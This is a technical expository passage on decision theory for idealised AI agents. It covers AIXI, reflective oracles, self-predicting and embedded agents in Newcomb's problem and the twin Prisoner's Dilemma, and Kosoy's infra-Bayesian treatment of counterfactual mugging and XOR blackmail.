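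## What if the predictor runs the agent, or the agent predicts itself?

AIXI's hypotheses are all computer programs, and no program can do everything AIXI does, so none of them can describe a predictor that runs AIXI. A theoretical device called a reflective oracle extends the hypotheses to cover such predictors, but an agent with the right hypothesis may still take both boxes. An agent that predicts its own actions together with its observations treats each action as evidence about agents like itself. This can lead it to take one box, or to cooperate with a copy of itself, if its beliefs link its own choice strongly enough to the prediction or to the copy's choice.

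### A predictor that AIXI cannot compute

Omega could forecast an agent's choice by giving a copy of the agent the same history and watching what the copy does. No environment program can do this for AIXI in every situation. To choose an action, AIXI compares values that depend on infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing anything. A computer can keep improving its estimates of these values, but it can't always tell whether better estimates would change which action ranks highest.

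*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* distinguishes exact AIXI from an approximate version that may fall slightly short of the best value. The approximate version is limit-computable, but the exact version is not. Omega would need more than an ordinary computer to run either one.

In a single game this hardly matters to AIXI. Omega's forecast is one bit, and a program that models the opaque box as full or empty can contain that bit without calculating it. The same is true of any finite number of forecasts. In an endless game, there may be no program that generates the whole sequence of forecasts, and then AIXI's predictions aren't guaranteed to converge on the truth. But if AIXI takes both boxes in every round, the opaque box is always empty, and a very short program predicts everything AIXI will see.

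Omega may also be able to forecast AIXI's choice without running it. If Omega knows that linked programs have less than 0.1 per cent of AIXI's weight and that stopping programs are negligible, it can deduce that AIXI will take both boxes. Estimating those weights is the hard part, and it is harder still if AIXI's programs contain detailed simulations of Omega, because AIXI's choice may then depend on what Omega guesses about it.

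### An agent that simulates the predictor

A different problem arises in the opposite situation, where Omega is an ordinary program and the agent has read its code and has far more computing power. Before choosing, the agent runs the code to find out what Omega forecast, which tells it what is in the opaque box. It will then take both boxes, because doing so adds $1,000 to whatever is there. Omega can work this out with a short argument, even with less computing power, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent calculates that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

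This problem is usually called "agent simulates predictor". An EDT agent too slow to run Omega's code could rely only on Omega's track record, so it would take one box and probably find the million. The extra computing power therefore makes an EDT agent poorer. The problem is also difficult for updateless theories. An updateless agent already sets aside what it has observed, but here it would also have to set aside something it has calculated, and it is unclear which calculations it should set aside.

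When AIXI learns that Omega's code returns "both boxes", it moves weight from full programs to empty ones. This shift doesn't affect its choice, which depends on the weight of linked programs. AIXI hasn't looked into the box, so no observation has eliminated the linked programs, but they now need extra bits to specify that Omega's code did something different in this one game. This probably makes them more than ten bits longer than the other programs. If so, AIXI takes both boxes.

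If the agent and the predictor are both ordinary programs and each runs the other, neither finishes, because the agent runs the predictor, which runs the agent, and so on. A theory of agents that predict each other needs a way to stop this regress.

### Reflective oracles

Game theorists encountered the same regress when studying learning. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each player's prior gives some weight to what the others actually do. This condition, which they called a grain of truth, is hard to satisfy when every player is a Bayesian who responds optimally to its own beliefs, because each player's list of possible opponents then has to include the optimal responses of players with similar lists.

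*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player considers only a list of policies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. The list also includes a policy that never defects first. The best response to any beliefs about these policies is on the list, so the players have a grain of truth. If we add "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be on the list. Adding that response changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may also be missing from the list.

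Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, solve this problem for a very large class of policies. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a computer can't. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Let $T$ be a program that may toss coins and prints 0 or 1, let $x$ be its input, and let $p$ be a fraction. The question is whether $T$ prints 1 on input $x$ with a probability greater than $p$. The answer must satisfy

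$$O(T,x,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(T \text{ prints } 1\mid x) > p\\ 0 & \text{if } P(T \text{ prints } 0\mid x) > 1-p\end{cases}$$

In all other cases, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. These cases arise when the probability is exactly $p$, or when $T$ sometimes prints nothing.

The oracle can avoid contradictions because it is allowed to randomise. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to print 1 than 0, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always print 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always print 1, so the answer would be wrong either way. Suppose instead that the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, so the program prints 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were below one half, the program would print 1 more than half the time,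 so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, which contradicts $q$ being below one half. The same argument in reverse rules out any $q$ above one half. A consistent oracle must therefore answer yes with probability one half.

Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and that a reflective oracle can't be used to decide whether an arbitrary program halts, because its random answers hide too much information. They use such an oracle to define a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to the oracle can produce. The agent's own optimal policy is also computable with the oracle, so its hypotheses include environments that contain other agents exactly like it.

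### What these agents do in games

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, no agent could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ this way. Leike and colleagues prove that if each agent knows the game and the other agents' policies, all of them can have optimal policies at once, even though each policy depends on the others. These policies form a Nash equilibrium.

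Agents that have to learn what game they are playing may not reach an equilibrium, even with a grain of truth. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose that, because of dogmatic priors, the first player believes it must repeat heads, heads, tails forever, and the second believes it must always show heads. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds, although it could win all of them by always showing heads. Each player expects disaster if it deviates, so neither learns that it could do better. Agents that use Thompson sampling explore enough to avoid this problem. Leike and colleagues prove that in any computable game, the probability that each agent is playing within $\varepsilon$ of its best response approaches 1.

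*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues including Leike and Taylor, corrects the earlier paper. Wyeth and colleagues say that the earlier paper did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem entirely correctly, because it concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling. The new paper proves that ordinary Bayesian players converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium when they know which game they are repeating. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising for games whose equilibria require players to randomise, since a Bayesian never needs to.

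Leike and colleagues don't discuss Newcomb's problem, but their agents can face it. Suppose Omega asks the oracle whether the agent, given its history, will take one box with a probability above one half, and fills the opaque box if the answer is yes. The whole world is now a program with access to the oracle, so the agent's hypotheses include it. Suppose also that the agent is certain of this hypothesis. Omega's question is about the agent's policy and doesn't take the action being considered as input, so the probability $q$ that the oracle answers yes is the same for both actions. As in CDT's calculation, taking both boxes is better by the contents of the clear box, and the agent does so with certainty. The oracle therefore has to answer no, and the opaque box is empty. Game theory gives the same result if we treat Omega as a second player that earns a point for a correct forecast. In a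 single game, the only Nash equilibrium is for Omega to forecast two boxes and for the agent to take two.

An agent that is still learning also has linked programs among its hypotheses, and the oracle affects how well they do in a repeated game. Without an oracle, a program that settles the contents before the choice needs a schedule of full and empty boxes, which grows longer as the agent's choices vary. A program that queries the oracle about the agent needs no schedule. Like a linked program, it predicts a full box whenever the agent takes one box and an empty box whenever the agent takes both. Neither program ever predicts wrongly, so further rounds don't change the ratio of their weights.

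If only these two programs remain, the agent takes one box in its last round as long as the linked program is no more than nine bits longer than the other. The linked program may well be shorter, because the rule "full if the action is one box" doesn't require a description of the agent. In that case, the agent would have a grain of truth and still take one box, because most of its weight would be on a false hypothesis that is simpler than the true one. The oracle ensures that the agent can represent a predictor that runs it, but the agent's choice still depends on its prior.

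### An agent that predicts its own actions

Catt and colleagues define Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions. It keeps AIXI's mixture of environments and adds a mixture of policies that it might be following. For each action, it calculates the reward it would expect if it took that action now and followed the mixture of policies afterwards. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. The mixture of policies learns to predict these choices, so the agent gradually develops a good policy without searching through every possible future.

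Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's if Self-AIXI's own policy is in its mixture of policies and its shortfall from the best possible value does not grow too much after an action it would not normally take. They left the search for suitable mixtures to later work. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. In Catt and colleagues' experiments, a computable approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

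Self-AIXI's self-knowledge doesn't affect what it does in a single Newcomb's problem. Its mixture of policies is independent of its mixture of environments, so it learns nothing about what is in the box from learning that it is the kind of agent that takes one box. In the last cycle, the mixture of policies has no later actions to predict, so Self-AIXI chooses the same action as AIXI.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a group at Google that includes Hutter, replaces the two mixtures with one. Its hypotheses are "universes", each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards. Let $w(\lambda\mid h)$ be the weight of universe $\lambda$ after history $h$, and let $\lambda(a\mid h)$ be the probability that this universe gives to action $a$. When the agent considers $a$, the weight becomes

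$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\sum_{\lambda'}w(\lambda'\mid h)\,\lambda'(a\mid h)}$$

Universes in which the agent was likely to take this action gain weight, and the others lose it. The agent then predicts its next observation with the new weights and takes the action with the highest expected reward. This is Everitt and colleagues' action-evidential rule, applied to an agent that is uncertain about what kind of agent it is. The paper gives two reasons for choosing this rule over a causal one. The rule allows new forms of cooperation, and it is closer to how today's foundation models work, since they estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions.

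In Newcomb's problem, such an agent takes one box if it is unsure of its own policy and its universes contain an accurate Omega. In universes where it takes one box, Omega has examined a one-boxing agent and filled the box.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between similar agents

Suppose two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other agent does, so the only Nash equilibrium of a single round is for both to defect.

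Let $m$ be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, and assume that it is the same whichever choice the first agent makes. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: } 3m \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } m+5(1-m)=5-4m$$

Cooperating is better when $7m>5$, that is, when the probability of a match is above 5/7 (about 71 per cent). An exact copy in the same situation always makes the same choice, so cooperating with it earns 3 and defecting earns 1.

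An agent can expect a match without any influence between the players. Suppose that it gives equal weight to two universes. In the first, both agents have a 90 per cent chance of cooperating, and in the second, both have a 10 per cent chance. Within each universe the two choices are independent. If the agent considers cooperating, the weight of the first universe rises to 0.9, and the probability that the other agent cooperates is

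$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$$

If the agent considers defecting, the probability that the other agent cooperates is 18 per cent. Cooperating is therefore worth 2.46 and defecting 1.72, so the agent cooperates. A causal agent would keep equal weights on the two universes and give the other agent a 50 per cent chance of cooperating whatever it did. It would defect, because it would value cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3. If the chances in the two universes were 80 and 20 per cent instead, the probability of a match would be 68 per cent, and the evidential agent would defect too.

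### Why simplicity favours similar agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses mutual information to measure how much an agent's policy reveals about the rest of the universe. For example, if an agent has one of two equally likely policies and another agent is certain to have the same one, learning its own policy gives the first agent one bit of information about the other. If the mutual information is zero, the agent makes the same choices as an agent with separate beliefs about itself and its environment. The paper proves that under the Solomonoff prior it is always positive.

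This is because similar agents take fewer bits to describe together than unrelated ones. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits and the instruction "use the same program again" takes 20, a universe with two copies takes about 1,020 bits. A universe with two unrelated 1,000-bit programs takes about 2,000, so its weight is smaller by a factor of $2^{980}$. The paper concludes that a simplicity prior supports assigning a high initial probability to facing a copy.

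This comparison overstates the case because it considers only one alternative to the copy. The copy should be compared with the combined weight of all other programs of the same length, and there may be nearly $2^{1{,}000}$ of them. In this example, the universes with a different second agent could together outweigh the universe with a copy by up to $2^{20}$, or about a million to one. The size of the initial belief depends on how briefly the prior can express "the same again", not on the length of the agent's program.

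Evidence can offset the 20 bits. Each time the other agent makes a choice that a copy would make, and that the different agents would have made only half the time, the relative weight of the copy doubles, so twenty such rounds would be enough. The agent can therefore test whether the other agent behaves like a copy before it faces an important choice. In a single Newcomb's problem, nothing AIXI sees before its choice can change the relative weights of linked and unlinked programs.

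### What the convergence theorem guarantees

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* introduces equilibria that do not assume the others' choices would stay the same. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions reveal about the others. Those beliefs must also match what happens when all the agents follow their policies. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also share a view of how their policies may be related, and they use it to judge what would happen if one of them acted differently. If no agent treats its own action as evidence about the others, a subjective embedded equilibrium leads to the same course of play as some Nash equilibrium.

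The paper's main theorem is about agents that play the same game forever. It makes these assumptions:

- Each agent sees every action and knows its own payoffs.
- Each agent gives a positive probability to every possible history and action.
- Each agent's mixture of universes includes the true one, or at least never gives any course of events less than some fixed fraction of its true probability.
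- Each agent always takes the action that is best according to its mixture.

Under these assumptions, for any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a round after which, with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the agents are in an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium. This means their policies are best responses to their beliefs, and their predictions are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth.

The third assumption, a grain of truth for a world that includes the agent itself, is hard to meet. Wyeth and Hutter's action-evidential variant of AIXI fails to meet it when it uses Solomonoff's original hypotheses, because the agent's planning is harder to compute than any of them, so none can generate its behaviour. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter show that the agent fails to learn from certain adversarial sequences that no computer could generate. The later paper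 avoids this with reflective oracles, or with a new construction called the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can also use.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the agents may never cooperate. The paper shows this with two identical agents that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and care only about the current round. Each agent assigns prior probability $\alpha$ to facing a copy of itself and $1-\alpha$ to facing an agent whose policy is drawn independently from the same list as its own. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates when it thinks a copy is more likely than an independent draw.

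Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy drawn from the list defects in each of the first $k$ rounds if the other player does too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the odds in favour of a copy are $\alpha$ to $(1-\alpha)m_k$, because a copy needs only one draw from the list to explain both players' actions. The agent therefore cooperates once

$$\alpha>\frac{m_k}{1+m_k}$$

For example, suppose that 10 per cent of the list's weight is on policies that keep defecting for as long as the other player does, and that the remaining weight halves with each round of mutual defection. The agent's probability of facing a copy then changes as follows:

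| Rounds of mutual defection | If $\alpha$ is 20% | If $\alpha$ is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 31% | 9% |
| 2 | 43% | 14% |
| 3 | 54% | 20% |
| No limit | They now cooperate | Approaches 34% |

With a prior of 20 per cent, both agents defect three times and then always cooperate. With a prior of 5 per cent, they defect forever, although they are identical and would both do better by cooperating. Their predictions become more and more accurate, so this is an equilibrium of the same kind. The theorem covers both outcomes, which differ only because of the prior.

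### Actions the agent is sure not to take

An agent that always cooperates needs to know what would happen if it defected, but it never observes this. The evidential rule gives no answer if the probability of defecting is zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* handles this with a series of models in which the probability of the untaken action is positive but shrinks towards zero. The agent then uses the limit of these models' predictions.

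The result depends on the choice of series. Suppose two agents always cooperate, and each model in the series assigns the small remaining probability to both defecting. Defecting is then evidence that the other agent defects too, so cooperation is an equilibrium. If the remaining probability is instead on one agent defecting while the other cooperates, defecting appears to earn the highest payoff, so cooperation is not an equilibrium. Both series approach the same actual behaviour, so the agents can't learn from experience which one is right.

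Very small probabilities raise the same difficulty. With the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent might assign a 99.9 per cent chance to cooperating along with its copy, 0.09 per cent to a hardware fault that makes it alone defect, and 0.01 per cent to both agents turning out to be defectors. If it considers defecting, the fault is nine times as likely as both being defectors, so it gives the other agent a 90 per cent chance of cooperating. Defecting is then worth 4.6 and cooperating about 3, so it defects. Its copy makes the same calculation, and each gets 1.

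Once an agent is nearly certain that it will cooperate, it keeps cooperating only if a cause that both agents share accounts for more than half of its remaining probability of defecting. So even an exact copy keeps cooperating only if it believes that an unexpected choice would be evidence about the program the two agents share, rather than about its own hardware.

This limit also brings back the problem of the agent that simulates the predictor. If the agent knows its own program and has calculated that Omega forecast two boxes, it takes one box only in universes where something went wrong after the forecast. Taking one box is then no evidence of a full box, so the agent takes both. It does better if it is uncertain which policy it follows, because taking one box is then evidence that Omega examined a one-boxing program.

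### Paying for good news

The embedded agent uses the action-evidential rule, so the objections to EDT also apply to it. With suitable beliefs, it avoids the kitten because stroking it would be evidence of something bad, and it pays the researcher who writes about the scandal.

The agent can also pay for good news about itself. Suppose its hardware is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and sound hardware will earn it 10 later. It can pay 1 for a badge that does nothing. It believes that agents with sound hardware buy the badge 60 per cent of the time and agents with faulty hardware 40 per cent of the time. The probability that its hardware is sound is therefore 0.6 given that it buys and 0.4 given that it refuses. Buying is worth $0.6\times10-1=5$ and refusing is worth $0.4\times10=4$, so the agent buys the badge.

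The calculation has the same form as the one that leads the agent to cooperate with its copy. Defenders of evidential reasoning can reply with Eells's argument from self-knowledge. The agent is about to buy the badge because of a calculation about expected rewards, which would come out the same on sound and faulty hardware. If its universes represent this, the purchase is no evidence about the hardware, and the agent keeps its money. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a better model of itself would instead preserve the link between the agent's choice and its copy's, because the copy is performing the same calculation.

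This reply is promising, but the rule treats both kinds of link the same way. The agent gets the right answer only if its prior gives more weight to universes that correctly describe why it acts, but the theorem requires accurate predictions only about what actually happens. The reply also fails for the researcher's message, because the researcher predicts the agent's calculation. Paying therefore remains good news however well the embedded agent understands itself, so it still pays.

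## How does a quasi-Bayesian agent come to take one box?

A quasi-Bayesian agent takes one box if it gives enough weight to a hypothesis in which the forecast is an unknown guess and a false guess earns the agent an unlimited reward. The agent plans for the worst case, which is never a false guess, so it plans as if the forecast will be correct. One-boxing then guarantees $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for two-boxing. Kosoy's construction doesn't require the agent to run Omega's program, consult a reflective oracle or predict its own choice. It also handles problems in which CDT, EDT or both do badly.

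### Murphy's guess

Kosoy treats a hypothesis as a game between the agent and Murphy, an imagined opponent who picks the worst environment that the hypothesis allows. Murphy replaces each of Omega's forecasts with a guess that the agent can't see. The guess has the same effects as the forecast, so if Murphy guesses "one box", the opaque box contains the million. The agent gets the ordinary payoff if its action matches the guess, and otherwise gets an unlimited reward through the Nirvana trick.

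| | Murphy guesses one box | Murphy guesses two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | Unlimited | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the agent plans to do, Murphy's best reply is to guess correctly. The agent picks the row with the higher worst-case payoff, so it takes one box.

Without the Nirvana trick, an agent following the worst-case rule takes both boxes. The worst case for either action is that the opaque box is empty, so the agent gets nothing for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

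The reward for a false guess in this table can be finite, and Kosoy allows a "sufficiently large" reward instead of an infinite one. Any amount above $1,000 makes one-boxing the better choice, and any amount of at least $1,000,000 also gives one-boxing the correct value.

The basic construction fails if the agent can surprise Murphy by choosing at random. Suppose a false guess pays the agent $3 million, and the agent tosses a coin that Murphy can't foresee. If Murphy guesses one box, the agent expects half of $1 million plus half of $3 million, or $2 million. If Murphy guesses two boxes, it expects $1,500,500. Even in the worst case, the coin toss beats the $1 million that one-boxing guarantees, and raising the reward for false guesses only increases its advantage. Kosoy avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can't randomise against Omega, so it chooses only among policies that fix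 every action.

### How the agent learns this hypothesis

In her interview with Filan, Kosoy says she uses a guess because a standard hypothesis takes only the agent's actions as input, so it can't represent that something in the world will predict them. The hypothesis has to leave the predictor's behaviour open, and the Nirvana trick then removes the possibilities in which the predictor is wrong.

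If Omega is accurate, the agent never observes anything that contradicts this hypothesis. The agent never receives the unlimited reward, but under the hypothesis, that reward comes only after a false forecast, which never happens. Whatever policy the agent follows, its history matches one of the ways Murphy could have guessed.

In the repeated game, the hypothesis guarantees a million dollars a round to an agent that takes one box. Kosoy's learning agents are supposed to earn, in the long run, at least what any true hypothesis in their prior guarantees. An agent that kept taking both boxes would earn only $1,000 a round, so an agent that meets this standard must come to take one box. An agent can meet the standard only if its prior contains no hypotheses in which taking one box even once does permanent damage, and such hypotheses are an obstacle for AIXI too.

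In a single game there is no time to learn, and the agent's choice depends on its prior. Suppose that it gives weight $w$ to the hypothesis with Murphy's guess, and the rest to ordinary hypotheses in which the box is already full or already empty. Since the agent averages over hypotheses and takes the minimum only within each one, the difference in value is

$$V(\text{one}) - V(\text{two}) = 1{,}000{,}000w - 1{,}000$$

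The agent takes one box if $w$ is above 0.1 per cent. AIXI has the same threshold for its linked programs, because in this problem Murphy's game guarantees the same rewards that a linked program gives. The two kinds of hypothesis differ in problems where the forecast is about something the agent never gets to do.

### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for a payment. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent a much larger prize, but only if Omega predicts the agent would have paid on heads.

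CDT and EDT both refuse to pay. By the time Omega asks, the agent knows that the coin has landed heads, so paying only loses money. Before the toss, either kind of agent would have chosen to commit itself to paying. AIXI also refuses in a single game. Linked programs can't change this, because on tails the agent makes no decision about paying, so an environment program has no input from which to work out what the agent would have done on heads.

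Repeating the problem doesn't help a simple learner. Each time Omega asks for money, the learner loses money if it pays and loses nothing if it refuses. A learner that compares these results will stop paying, and Omega will then stop giving it prizes. Kosoy says ordinary reinforcement learning fails here, although she expects it to succeed in the repeated Newcomb's problem.

In Kosoy's version, the prize is 1 and the payment is 0.1. Each round begins with Murphy's hidden guess about whether the agent would pay if asked. The coin then lands, with these results:

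- On tails, the agent gets 1 if Murphy guessed "pays" and 0 if Murphy guessed "refuses". Nothing tests the guess.
- On heads, if the guess is true, the agent loses 0.1 by paying or gets 0 by refusing.
- On heads, if the guess is false, the agent gets 2, less the 0.1 if it pays.

The expected reward per round for each combination is:

| | Murphy guesses "pays" | Murphy guesses "refuses" | Worst case |
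|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | ½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.1) = 0.45 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 1.9 = 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Refuse when asked | ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 | 0 |

The agent pays because paying guarantees 0.45 a round and refusing guarantees 0. The reward of 2 for a false guess is again larger than necessary, since any reward above 0.1 would make the agent pay. With a reward of at least 1, paying guarantees its true value of 0.45.

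Kosoy says the same construction covers a version that replaces the coin with a calculation too hard for the agent, such as finding a remote digit of pi. To the agent, the results of such calculations look just like coin tosses.

### Staying with the plan after the coin lands

This solution requires the agent to keep to its policy when Omega asks for money. Suppose the agent instead discards the tails branch and recalculates. Paying now gives −0.1 if Murphy guessed "pays" and 1.9 if Murphy guessed "refuses", so its worst case is −0.1. Refusing gives 2 or 0, so its worst case is 0. The agent would refuse, and an Omega that foresaw this would never give it the prize.

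Kosoy and Appel's update rule prevents the change of mind by keeping a record of the discarded branch. Aryal and colleagues, who programmed a simple version of the rule, store two extra numbers with each probability distribution. The scale $\lambda$ is the probability that the distribution gave to the branch that occurred, and the offset $b$ is the expected reward from the branches that didn't. The value of a policy under that distribution is

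$$\lambda \times (\text{expected reward from here on}) + b$$

After heads, $\lambda$ is ½ for either guess. If Murphy guessed "pays", the offset is ½ × 1 = 0.5, because that guess would have earned the prize on tails. The offset is 0 if Murphy guessed "refuses". Paying is therefore worth ½ × (−0.1) + 0.5 = 0.45 under the first guess and ½ × 1.9 + 0 = 0.95 under the second. The values for paying and refusing are the same as before the toss, so the agent still pays. The full rule also rescales all the values at the end, which doesn't affect their order.

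An ordinary Bayesian agent can ignore the offset because it has only one overall distribution, so the discarded branches add the same amount to every option still open to it. A quasi-Bayesian agent has several distributions with different offsets, and the offsets can change which distribution is worst.

### Predictors that make mistakes

One objection to the Nirvana trick is that Newcomb's problem already specifies what happens after a wrong prediction. An agent that takes one box when Omega expected two gets nothing, so a model that gives it an unlimited reward seems to describe a different problem.

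Kosoy replies that the meaning of such a counterfactual depends on the observer. From the agent's point of view, it would reach Nirvana if it escaped the prediction. From Omega's point of view, the agent would get nothing and find out that its beliefs were wrong. For anyone else, the counterfactual is about what follows from an event that has no chance of happening. Another answer is to keep the original payoffs and add a rich bystander who will pay a billion dollars to anyone who proves Omega wrong. The worst cases are then the same as in Murphy's game, and the bystander never has to pay.

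These replies assume a perfect predictor. If Omega is right only 99 per cent of the time, some forecasts are false, and an agent that expected an unlimited reward from them would soon learn that they don't bring one. Kosoy therefore treats an imperfect predictor as a perfect one with random noise added. Murphy guesses as before, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the opaque box holds the opposite of what the guess requires. The agent reaches Nirvana only if Murphy's guess is false, whatever is in the box.

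| | Murphy guesses one box | Murphy guesses two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | Unlimited |
| Take both boxes | Unlimited | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 |

The worst cases are now $990,000 and $11,000, the same values that EDT gives. The agent uses the real payoffs for Omega's mistakes. If it takes one box and finds it empty, it can attribute this to noise and keep the hypothesis.

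With Aryal and colleagues' prizes of $10 and $1, the same method shows that one-boxing guarantees $10\alpha$ at accuracy $\alpha$, while two-boxing guarantees $\alpha + 11(1-\alpha) = 11 - 10\alpha$. One-boxing is therefore better above 55 per cent accuracy, which is the threshold their agent follows. But their simulations don't test Kosoy's construction, because their agent's beliefs can depend directly on its policy, so it needs neither a hidden guess nor an unlimited reward.

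### Predictors that forecast probabilities

A predictor that gives only a probability that the agent will take one box needs a different treatment. If Omega gives a 70 per cent chance of one-boxing and the agent takes both boxes, that single choice doesn't show whether the forecast was true or false. Kosoy tests the forecasts over many rounds by imagining a gambler who bets against Omega.

In each round, the gambler bets a dollar that the agent will take one box, at the odds implied by Omega's forecast $p$. If the agent takes both boxes, the gambler loses the dollar. If the agent takes one box, the gambler wins $1/p - 1$ dollars. When $p$ is the agent's true probability of one-boxing, the bet is fair:

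$$p\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)-(1-p)=0$$

If Omega's forecasts are too low, the gambler wins money on average. For each whole number $n$, the agent has a hypothesis that the gambler's winnings never reach $n$ dollars, so under that hypothesis the agent reaches Nirvana if they do. Murphy may choose any forecasts that keep the winnings below $n$ dollars.

Suppose $n$ is 100 and the agent takes one box in every round. If Murphy always forecasts 80 per cent, the gambler wins 25 cents a round and reaches the limit after 400 rounds, so Murphy must raise the forecasts towards 100 per cent. Omega fills the box with probability $p$, so the agent loses an average of $1{,}000{,}000(1-p)$ a round compared with a guaranteed $1,000,000. Since $1-p$ is never more than $1/p-1$, the gambler's winnings in that round, the total cost over the game is less than $100 million. Over a million rounds, that is less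 than $100 a round, and the average reward approaches $1,000,000.

An agent that always takes both boxes has no such protection, because the gambler loses every bet. Murphy can forecast a zero chance of one-boxing forever and leave the agent with $1,000 a round. One-boxing therefore has the better worst case. Bell and colleagues' value-based learners, by contrast, can settle only on two-boxing against this kind of predictor.

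The test is flawed if the gambler always stakes one dollar and has unlimited credit. Suppose the agent takes one box half the time and Omega correctly forecasts this. The gambler then wins or loses a dollar with equal probability each round, and their total winnings will eventually pass any limit. Every hypothesis in the family would then be false even though Omega is accurate. One fix is to start the gambler with one dollar and have them stake half their wealth each round. If Omega's forecasts are accurate, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $n$ dollars is then at most $1/n$, so some hypothesis in the family is almost certain to be true. If the agent always takes one box and the forecasts stay too low by a fixed amount, the gambler's wealth still grows without limit.

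### Replacing Nirvana with a contradiction

Kosoy told Filan that she first introduced the unlimited reward as an ad hoc device. She and Appel later noticed that it follows from allowing a set of possibilities to be empty. Adding possibilities to a set can lower its worst case but never raise it, so an empty set has the highest worst case, which mathematicians define as infinity. A hypothesis can therefore treat a false forecast as impossible by leaving the set of possibilities after it empty, and the worst-case rule then assigns that event an unlimited reward.

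*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a later online introduction to the theory, turns this idea into a general method for problems with predictors. The hypothesis has a hidden state that records both the policy Omega has forecast and the agent's observations so far in the round. At the start of each round, the forecast may be any policy. If the agent's action agrees with the forecast policy, the rules of the original problem determine what happens next. If the action contradicts it, all the probability on that branch disappears.

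Probabilities that can disappear need a new mathematical object. A contribution assigns a number to each outcome, as a probability distribution does, but the numbers may add up to less than 1. The missing part represents the probability of a contradiction. A supracontribution is a set of contributions that meets four conditions:

- It includes the contribution that gives every outcome zero.
- It includes every average of its members.
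- If it includes a contribution, it also includes every smaller one, meaning one that gives no outcome a larger number.
- It includes the limit of any sequence of its members.

In this theory, these sets are called fuzzy because a distribution can belong to one partially. If we must multiply all of a distribution's probabilities by 0.99 before a supracontribution contains it, the distribution is a member to degree 0.99.

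This version measures losses instead of rewards, on a scale from 0 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. The expected loss under a contribution is the sum of each outcome's loss times the number the contribution assigns to it. For each policy, the agent assumes the contribution with the highest expected loss, and it chooses the policy for which that loss is lowest. Smaller contributions never have higher expected losses, so including them in the set doesn't change the result.

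In Newcomb's problem, winning the million has a loss of 0 and winning a thousand has a loss of 1. If the agent takes one box, a forecast of one box gives a loss of 0. A forecast of two boxes leads to a contradiction, so all the probability disappears and the loss is also 0. If the agent takes both boxes, a forecast of one box likewise leads to a contradiction and a loss of 0, but a forecast of two boxes gives a loss of 1. The highest loss is 0 for taking one box and 1 for taking both, so the agent takes one box.

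### XOR blackmail

Part of the probability may survive when a forecast is wrong. This happens in XOR blackmail, which has the same structure as Soares and Fallenstein's case of the researcher and the scandal. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of these is true".) There is a 1 per cent chance that the agent's house has termites, which would cause $1 million of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent. The blackmailer sends a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these statements is true:

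- There are no termites, and the agent will pay.
- There are termites, and the agent won't pay.

The letter states this rule. As in the scandal case, EDT pays because paying is good news, and CDT refuses.

A loss of $1 million counts as 1 and a loss of $1,000 as 0.001. The agent's policy is what it would do if it received the letter. If the agent is forecast to pay, it receives the letter whenever there are no termites, which is 99 per cent of the time. If it is forecast to refuse, it receives the letter only when there are termites, which is 1 per cent of the time.

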